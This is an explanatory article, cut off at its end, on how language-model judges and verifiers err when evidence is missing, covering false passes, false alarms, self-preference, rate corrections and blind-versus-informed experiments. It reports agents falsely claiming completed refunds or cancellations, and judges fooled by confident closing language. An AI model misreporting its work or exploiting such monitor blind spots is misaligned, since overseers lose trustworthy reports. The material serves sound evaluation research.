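# How Language-Model Judges and Verifiers Err When Evidence Is Missing: False Passes, False Alarms and Self-Preference

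## What judges and verifiers are, and what they can see

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to evaluate a piece of work. The work is usually another model's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, a computer program, or the record of a task that an AI agent carried out. Whoever sets up the judge writes a prompt explaining what to look for and pastes in the work and any accompanying material. The judge returns a grade, often with a few sentences of reasoning.

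*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge of this kind as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is its context (instructions, criteria, reference material) and ŷ is the verdict. A fact that appears in neither x nor C can influence the verdict only if the model learned it in training. A model can't have learned in training, for example, whether a particular shop refunded a particular customer this morning.

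A verifier is any judge or program that decides whether an agent finished a task or met a requirement. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort the verifiers that developers use in training into three groups. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the work, for instance by putting a program through a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language-model judges. Ordinary programs make mistakes too. For example, a checker that compares text character by character rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

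Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheaper substitute for human graders on open-ended questions. Researchers were already trying out language models as judges, but by their account nobody had studied the approach systematically. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. One of their sample questions asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The question and answer contain nearly everything a grader needs for a task like that, so high agreement on it is no evidence that a judge can tell what happened outside the text.

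### Where judges work

Some benchmarks use language-model judges to grade answers. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 separate grading criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). A simple program can't check some of these criteria, such as those about tone.

Companies also use judges to monitor agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as an order lookup or a payment service. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a monitoring system at Meta, where each agent answers customers from one merchant's catalogue, price list and written procedures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the practitioners behind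 86 deployed systems and found that about 74% of the systems still relied mainly on human evaluation, with judges as a supplement.

In training, the verdict is used as a reward. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a separate model that grades the outputs of the model being trained. In a common version of the method, the model produces a group of responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The procedure treats a mistaken 1 the same as a correct one, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

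The last major use is reviewing code and documents. For coding agents, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using tests to check correctness and a judge to assess overall code quality. In medicine, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare an AI-drafted clinical note with the consultation transcript.

### The form of the verdict

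The simplest verdict is pass or fail. Some developers allow a third, such as "not enough information", for cases the material does not settle.

A score is a number on a scale. One sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The prompt has slots only for the question and the response, so a judge using it has to rate accuracy without a source to check against. Developers who need a decision set a threshold and treat every score above it as a pass.

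In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, and the order of the answers can sway the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, since one of two agents can win even when both fail to issue a refund.

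A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. The developer then combines the marks into a score, sometimes with weights. Some criteria describe defects, so meeting them lowers the score. Unlike a single number, a rubric shows which requirements the work failed, but it covers only those its writer thought to include.

### What a judge may receive

An invented case helps distinguish the possible inputs. A customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back. The shop's agent apologizes and says it has issued a $40 refund. The shop's policy requires the agent to check that the order is eligible before it pays, and to tell the customer to return the kettle within 14 days, because otherwise the shop will reverse the refund.

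| Input | In the refund case | What it lets a judge check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message | Whether the reply deals with what she asked |
| Final reply | The agent's message about the refund | Tone, clarity, contradictions within the reply |
| Source documents | The refund policy | Whether the reply fits the shop's rules |
| Reference answer | A good reply written by shop staff | Whether the agent's reply resembles it |
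| Trajectory | The agent's steps, its tool calls and the results that came back | Whether the agent checked eligibility and how the payment service responded |
| Final state of the environment | The shop's payment database | Whether the $40 moved |

Most judges receive only the items at the top of this table. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. Judges that check summaries, or answers drawn from retrieved documents, also get the source. Standard templates have no place for the policy the agent was supposed to follow or the tools it called. Kumar and colleagues call a judge blind when it lacks the material that the work had to be consistent with, and informed when it has that material.

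Reference answers help most when a question has one right answer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. A reference would help little in the kettle example, because the ideal reply also announces a $40 refund, so the agent's reply would resemble it whether or not the refund had been issued.

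The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript (its word for the trajectory) from the outcome. A travel agent may report a booked flight at the end of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's example of a refund task divides the grading accordingly. A judge with a rubric assesses empathy, clarity and whether the reply rests on the policy that the agent looked up. A program checks that the system lists the refund as processed, so no language model has to guess whether the refund exists. Another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100.

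Checking the database would not catch every error either. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent can refund the correct amount without doing the required eligibility check. The customer gets the same reply and the same money as after a proper refund, so the lapse shows only in the trajectory.

### Absent evidence, unused evidence and omissions

A judge can pass the agent's handling of the kettle for three different reasons, and much of the research on judges depends on telling them apart.

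Suppose the payment service was down and the refund never went through. The judge sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and it can't tell from these that the refund failed, because the reply would read the same if the payment had succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) documents a failure of this kind, in which an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this a false success, meaning a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts.

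The missing evidence can be a database record, but it can also be a fact that the judge would have to look up. The survey by You and colleagues points to facts of this second kind, such as whether a drug dosage matches current prescribing information. In either case, a better-worded prompt cannot supply the evidence. Someone has to add it to the input, or the judge needs tools to retrieve it, which is the approach the survey covers.

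If the judge has the whole trajectory, including the error message from the payment service, and still passes the reply, it has failed to use the evidence it was given. Mohammadi recorded such a miss by a judge that had every step of a support case and instructions to check each one. The agent's reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", but none of the steps mentioned a subscription. The judge found the procedure correct and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 0.92. Advani traces similar misses to confident closing language, which judges treated as a sign that the agent had finished the job.

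A judge can miss an omission even when it has the policy, the trajectory and the database record. Suppose that the $40 did go back to the customer, but the agent forgot to tell her to return the kettle within 14 days. Every sentence in the reply is true, so the judge can read it line by line and find nothing wrong. It has to work out from the policy what the reply should contain and then notice that one item is missing. Fox and colleagues suggest that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Omissions are a common error in their field. Three published audits of AI-drafted clinical notes put them at between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

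The same fault can fit different descriptions depending on what the judge received. The skipped eligibility check is an omission for a judge that reads the trajectory, because the trajectory lacks that step, but it is absent evidence for a judge that reads only the reply. The forgotten return instruction would also be absent evidence if the kettle judge had never received the policy. So a statement such as "judges miss skipped checks" means little unless we know what the judges were given.

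The verdict doesn't reveal the cause either, because it is a pass in every case. Changing the input and running the judge again can help identify the cause. If adding the database record turns the pass into a fail, the judge probably lacked the evidence before. If the verdict stays the same, adding more material of the same kind is unlikely to help.

### The names of the errors

Whatever the cause, a pass-or-fail judge can be wrong in two directions.

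| | The judge accepts the work | The judge rejects or flags the work |
|---|---|---|
| The work is correct | Correct pass: the $40 went back, and the judge accepts the reply | False alarm: the $40 went back, but the judge flags the refund as unproven |
| The work is faulty | False pass: no money moved, and the judge accepts the reply | Detection: no money moved, and the judge flags the reply |

Missing evidence can cause false passes or false alarms. A judge that can't see the payment record may accept a refund that never happened or flag one that did, depending on how it treats claims it can't check. A detection rate, the share of faulty work that a judge flags, therefore means little by itself, because a judge that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

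Self-preference is a difference in a judge's error rates between its own model's output and other models' output. A judge that passes 30 of every 100 failed refunds, whichever model ran the agent, is lenient. If it passes 30 of 100 when the agent runs on the judge's own model, but only 20 of 100 equally bad refunds from unrelated models, the extra ten are self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measure it as a ratio of two such rates, which would be 1.5 in this example. Self-preference can also show up in scores and pairwise choices, which have no pass mark.

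In research papers, the statistical term "false positive" can mean either a false pass or a false alarm, depending on whether the author counts good work or a fault as the "positive" result.

| Paper | What a "false positive" is | Which error that is |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi | A reward for an incorrect response | False pass |
| Pombal and colleagues | An unmet criterion that the judge marks as met | False pass, if meeting the criterion is good |
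| Mohammadi | A flag on a clean run | False alarm |
| Kumar and colleagues | A complaint about error-free text | False alarm |

The meaning of "positive" can change even within a single paper. Luo and Gao use it for a defect when their metrics count failures and for a success when their metrics count completed tasks. A low false-positive rate may therefore mean that a judge rarely passes bad work or that it rarely flags good work, and a judge can easily do one without the other.

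## What follows from a judge's input before any experiment

When the shop's agent refunds the right $40 but skips the eligibility check, a judge that reads only the customer's request and the reply receives the same text as after a proper refund. A language model's output usually varies a little between runs, so the judge may pass that text once and flag it the next time. But the chance of a flag depends only on the text, so if it is 40% after a proper refund, it is also 40% when the agent skips the check.

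Mohammadi states this argument for any judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply. The argument holds for every model and prompt. A stricter prompt may raise the detection rate on such faults, but it raises the false-alarm rate on the matching clean cases by the same amount. The argument doesn't cover judges that can call tools, retrieve documents or query the payment database, because they may receive different information in the faulty and clean cases.

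### Paired discrimination

A measure called paired discrimination shows whether a judge reacts to the fault or would have flagged the item anyway. The tester takes each faulty item together with a clean version that lacks only the fault, and compares the flag rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty items flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty version and no clean one, and 0 if it flags faulty and clean versions equally often. The expected score is 0 whenever the fault leaves the judge's input unchanged.

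A judge's detection rate alone doesn't show whether it does better than chance. Suppose a judge flags 40% of everything it reads, and 50 of 1,000 runs contain a fault it can't see. On average, it flags 20 of the 50 faulty runs and 380 of the 950 clean ones. Its detection rate is 40%, but only 20 of its 400 flags are right. That is 5%, the same as the share of faulty runs overall, so picking 400 runs at random would work as well.

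Comparing faulty runs with unpaired clean runs is not a safe substitute for pairing, because the two groups may contain different kinds of cases. Suppose half of the shop's cases end in a refund and half go to a human colleague, and the judge flags 60% of refund replies and none of the others. If the agent only ever skips the check on refunds, the judge flags 60% of the faulty runs and about 30% of the clean ones, simply because it flags refunds more often. Pairing each faulty refund with a clean version of the same refund removes this gap. Unpaired detection rates can also change even when the judge's input stays the same. In Mohammadi's test on 400 trajectories, one rate moved by up to 54 points after a change in the software that ran the model.

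Most sets of faults include some that leave a trace in the reply and some that don't. If 20 of 50 faults leave a trace, a judge that reads only the reply can't score above 20/50, or 0.4, because those 20 score at most 1 each and the other 30 score 0. A tester can find this ceiling before running any judge by counting how many of the faulty inputs differ from their clean versions.

Real agents seldom produce such exact matches. An agent whose payment call failed may write a vaguer reply, and a judge could notice that. The argument then limits the judge's score but doesn't force it to zero, because the judge can use only the differences that appear in its input.

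### From the pass rate to the true success rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how often a system succeeds. The share of work that the judge passes generally differs from the share that is correct, and one equation connects them:

p = g·TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

- p is the share of all the work that the judge passes.
- g is the share that is really correct.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct work that the judge passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 − TPR.
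- TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of faulty work that the judge flags, in other words its detection rate.

"Positive" means correct work here. The first term counts correct passes and the second counts false passes.

If g = 0.90, TPR = 0.98 and TNR = 0.25, then 900 of every 1,000 pieces of work are correct, and the judge passes 882 of them along with 75 of the 100 faulty ones. So p = 0.957, which makes the system look almost six points better than it is. These rates are plausible. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied the equation to 14 judges and typically found a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. When faulty work is rare, accuracy mostly measures how the judge treats correct work. Here the judge's accuracy is (882 + 25)/1,000, or 0.907, only slightly above the 0.900 that passing everything unread would give.

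Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for g:

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example this is 0.207/0.23, which gives back 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

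The denominator is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. When each fault is paired with its clean version, it equals paired discrimination. If it is zero, p is the same for every value of g, so no correction can recover the success rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists a judge better than random guessing as a condition for using the formula.

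A small index also magnifies errors. With an index of 0.23, an error of one point in p becomes an error of more than four points in g, since errors are multiplied by 1/0.23. Real differences shrink by the same factor. If a new version of the agent succeeds ten points more often, its pass rate rises by only 2.3 points. For comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's two rates were 0.871 and 0.968. These give an index of 0.84, so an error of one point grows only to about 1.2.

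Lee and colleagues show that the raw pass rate is too high when g, the true share of correct work, is below (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR), and too low when g is above it. For a judge that passes 30% of faulty work and rejects 10% of correct work, the crossover is at 75%. For the lenient judge in the example, it is at about 97%, so its raw pass rate is too high for nearly every system it grades.

### The price of measuring the judge

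Nobody knows TPR and TNR in advance. Someone has to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of work that humans have labelled and the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here n is the number of items the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and correct items in the calibration set. For the judge above, with n = 1,000 and 100 labelled items of each kind, the 95% margin is about 13 points either way. If humans instead labelled 200 randomly chosen items and the developer averaged those labels, the margin would be about 4 points, so using the judge and its correction would give a less precise estimate than using the labels alone.

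Better judges can reverse this. When the two rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition can hold only if both exceed about 85%. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on the Chatbot Arena data, the correction's 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

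If the judge flags nothing, p = 1, and the example judge's rates give g = 1.09, an impossible success rate of 109%. A judge that never flags anything produces the same result as a careful judge with no failures to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer transaction agents, concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data.

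### When the judge's error rates change from system to system

Labels are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to measure a judge's TPR and TNR once and reuse them for every system it grades. The formula allows this only if both rates stay the same, though the share of correct work may differ between the calibration set and the new system. Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over rival corrections, which also require that share to stay the same. Jain and colleagues also assume constant TPR and TNR but call this a strong assumption, noting that a judge's chance of catching a fault could depend on the kind of fault or on the model that made it.

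The identical-input argument gives a reason to expect a judge's detection rate to differ between agents. The rate is an average over faults that show in the reply and faults that don't, so it changes with the proportion of each, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 80% of replies with a visible fault and 5% of all other replies. Agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time, but half of A's faults are visible and only a fifth of B's are. The judge's true-negative rate (TNR), the share of failures it flags, is then 0.425 for A and 0.20 for B.

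| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Raw pass rate | 87.5% | 92% |
| Success rate after correction with A's rates | 80% | 92% |

B leads by 4.5 points on raw pass rates. Correcting both agents' pass rates with the rates measured on A widens this false gap to 12 points in favour of B, which hides its failures better. Self-preference also violates the condition.

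Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same rates for both models moved the estimate further from the truth, to 33 points behind, and its 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind excluded the true difference. Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

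A form of prediction-powered inference did better. It averages human labels on the graded system's own output and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that average. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. This method put Gemma ahead by about 15 points, which is the right direction but three times the true gap. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, its estimate was within about a point of the true gap. The shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead there too, even though the judge's index did not differ detectably between the models.

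Fiedler recommends that evaluation reports give both rates and the index, each with an interval, and that comparisons also give the difference in the index between systems. A clear difference rules out using the same rates for the systems, but the maths result shows that sharing rates may be unsafe even without one.

### Which default is right when evidence is missing

A judge whose input doesn't show whether the refund went through must still pass the reply, fail it or refer it to a human. The best choice depends on how likely a failure is and how bad each mistake would be.

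Let f be the probability that the work is faulty, given everything the judge can see. The expected loss from passing the work is f times the loss from a false pass. The expected loss from failing it is (1 − f) times the loss from a false alarm. The loss from sending it to review is the value of the reviewer's time, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Suppose f is 10%, the loss from a false alarm is 1 and the loss from a review is 0.5.

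| Cost of a false pass | Pass | Fail | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Review |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Pass |

The first row might describe a large payment and the second a minor courtesy in the reply. Passing is better than review when f is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false pass, which is 2.5% in the first row and 25% in the second.

This reasoning goes back to machines that read printed digits on business documents. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) assigns a loss to each kind of mistake, each correct reading and each refusal to decide. Reading a four as an asterisk, for example, might do less harm than reading it as a nine. The best machine takes whichever action, including refusal, has the lowest expected loss. A 1970 paper by Chow, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala,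 1977), gives a simpler rule for the case where all mistakes are equally bad. If the loss is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct reading and t for a refusal, the machine should refuse whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − t, which is 80% when t = 0.2.

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using the rule when the confidence scores are inexact estimates. A judge's stated confidence is a doubtful substitute for f, since the judge that missed an invented promise still reported a confidence of 0.92. When a fault leaves no trace in the reply, the judge can estimate f only from general knowledge. The shop's records of how often refunds fail are a better source.

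A single confidence threshold also misses cases where the evidence is present but contradictory. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a panel of judges that had evidence both for and against the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The label "conflicting" was available, but the panel returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96. More searching can fill a gap in the evidence, but it would not have helped here because the panel already had the evidence it needed to choose "conflicting".

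*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold from data. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, and human-labelled examples determine how uncertain the judge may be before it has to search the web and, if still uncertain, abstain. The method bounds the error rate among the verdicts the judge issues, but not the number of cases left for humans.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for the errors that remain after human review. Review is better than acceptance only if f exceeds the reviewers' remaining error rate plus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If 3% of cases in the first row of the table are still wrong after review, review costs 0.5 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.1, and failing everything becomes the lowest-cost option at 0.9. The identical-input argument also applies to people, because a reviewer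 who sees only the agent's reply can't tell that a payment failed. The cost of a useful review therefore has to include looking up the record.

The same arithmetic tests whether a judge is worth running. When a false pass is weighted 20, the lenient judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.25, has an average loss of about 1.52 per case, compared with 0.9 for failing every case unread. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison for verifiers that check an agent's steps before it carries them out. When missed errors were the main concern, verifiers that read long stretches of steps at once barely beat rejecting everything. Their advantage was at most 0.03 in five of six set-ups and 0.08 in the sixth, on a score that subtracts weighted false alarms from detections.

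Some tasks require a verifier to pass doubtful candidates. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers problems where valid solutions are rare, a false alarm discards something valuable, and a pass only sends the candidate to a human expert. The verifier must keep its false-alarm rate below a set limit and, within that limit, filter out as much invalid work as it can.

If a developer copies that default into a system that pays out money, the same errors have different consequences. Training also amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so f can rise, and a default that did little harm at the start may later do much more.

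An unreported default can also mislead. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 refunds and the evidence settles only 600 of them, 540 as correct and 60 as failed. The shop reports a success rate of 94% if the other 400 pass by default, and 54% if they fail. The evidence is the same in both cases, but readers can see what it showed only if the shop publishes the numbers of correct, failed and unsettled refunds separately.

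## Experiments that withhold the source from the judge

A judge that can't see a fault may pass both the faulty and the correct work or flag both, and the identical-input argument is consistent with either. To find out which happens, researchers have the same judge grade the same work twice, once with the source material and once without it.

One such case comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they gave no way to determine the cost. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge this answer without the passages, and in three runs it found nothing wrong. A careful system should decline to guess when information is missing, but one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the judge flagged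 the answer when it was also shown the passages.

### The same judge, blind and informed

Kumar and colleagues used seven public benchmarks, including news summaries, translations and answers drawn from retrieved passages. The blind and informed versions of each judge used the same model, prompt and scoring. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some tests also used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

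The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, where human labels record whether a document supports each claim. Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they pass. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Youden's index therefore rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55. A developer who corrected a pass rate for the judge's mistakes would multiply any error in that rate by roughly six to eight if the judge lacked the document, and by less than two if the judge had it.

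A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. On RAGTruth, Opus scored an F1 of 0.217 without the passages, while Gemini scored 0.336 with them. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. Within the price range tested, paying more for a judge barely improved results without the source, but three judges are too few to rule out that a much stronger model would do better from its own knowledge.

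The house-extension case is a false pass, but many of the blind judges' mistakes were false alarms. On FRANK, a benchmark of news summaries, blind Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones, so the detection rate alone would overstate its accuracy. When Gemini had the news article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences. Its detection rate also fell by about eight points, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms.

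On RAGTruth, the effect of the passages on detection depends on how the judge's complaints are matched to the marked errors. When a small language model decided whether a complaint identified an error, the passages raised detection from 65% to 91%. When any overlap between the judge's quotes and a marked error counted as a match, detection was 95% without the passages and 92% with them. Without the passages, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it covered most errors by accident. No person checked the language model's matching decisions, so the results scored directly from human labels deserve more weight.

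Supplying the source didn't always help. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. On translations from English, the share of marked errors that the judge found fell by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian when it had the source sentence. In these tasks, the judge made poor use of the evidence it was given.

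### Wrong documents, reference answers and questions

A judge can also receive irrelevant material that looks relevant. Kumar and colleagues replaced the passages behind each RAGTruth answer with passages of similar length from a different question. Compared with giving the judge no passages, this raised detection from 61% to 76%, but it also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right passages gave 92% detection and 7.5 false alarms. The wrong passages made the judge flag more correct material as well as more errors, so a developer who tracked only detection would have mistaken a retrieval fault for an improvement.

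Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the judge also had the correct source. Placing that source among ten others lowered detection from 92% to 87%. In a separate test, a judge given only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of its full-source detection rate but raised slightly more false alarms.

Reference answers helped on one task and hurt on another. When Gemini received a human-written summary along with the news article itself, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. A good summary leaves out most of an article, and Gemini apparently treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference summary omitted them. On factual questions with one right answer, the reference answer was more useful than the supporting text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852.

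On HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with invented ones, Kumar and colleagues found that a blind judge did better without the question, contrary to their prediction. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it had the supporting text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question leads the judge to come up with its own answer and use it as a reference. The two blind prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't prove this.

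### Questions the judge can't answer itself

If blind judges grade against their own answers, they should do well on questions they can answer and badly on the rest. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models each answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear majority.

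Five of the six models also served as judges, so for each question the researchers knew whether the judge could answer it. Each judge graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
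|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
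| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had itself answered wrong, though the gap was small for Yi. Given the human reference, GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong. It had therefore lacked a correct answer to compare with, and the difficulty of grading answers to hard questions doesn't explain its lower agreement.

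Writing out its own answer first didn't help GPT-4o judge responses to questions it couldn't answer. When it had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A small judge with good references can beat a large one without them. When each judge was tested on pairs from questions it had itself failed, Qwen 2.5 7B reached an agreement of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o without references.

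A reference must be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a human. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement was 0.69 when they were given human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake. These false references led judges to reject correct answers. This is a practical risk, because Krumdick and colleagues found wrong results or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark.

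The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models would answer many more of the questions. But the problem remains for harder questions, and developers most want to evaluate new models on tasks that existing models find difficult.

### When a system acts on a blind judge's complaints

A false alarm does little harm if nobody acts on it, but in many systems a model revises its work after reading the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements, such as length and format, that a program can check. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses covering 1,664 of these requirements. Gemini judged the responses, the models revised them, and the program checked the result. The blind judge saw only the response. For comparison, the models also made some revisions after a bare instruction to revise and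 others after a report from the checking program.

Smaller versions of the experiment covered 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of constraints met or answers correct.

| | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After the blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After the informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
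| After only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After the checking program's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction benchmark, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. The models fixed about as many constraints after the judge's report (90) as after a bare instruction to revise (98), but they broke 331 that they had already met, compared with 56 after the bare instruction. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else. Over repeated rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

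This test hid the whole task from the judge, which few developers would do. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not requirements such as format and length, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, whereas the instruction to revise had, on its own, raised it by about 6.

The results on the other two tasks are less clear. The factual questions come closest to an ordinary deployment, since the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Its feedback lowered results there by about four points, only slightly more than the three points lost when the model revised without feedback. On arithmetic, the instruction to revise without feedback lowered results by far the most, because the model changed many solutions that were already right. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, blind feedback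 again lowered results on all three tasks, though the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error. Informed feedback from Haiku raised all three, by 7, 16 and 6 points.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions with numerical pass marks and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their mark, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a theory of control systems failed, but the basic contrasts between blind and informed judges held up. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. All three authors work for the company Hosho.

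### Judges that hold back

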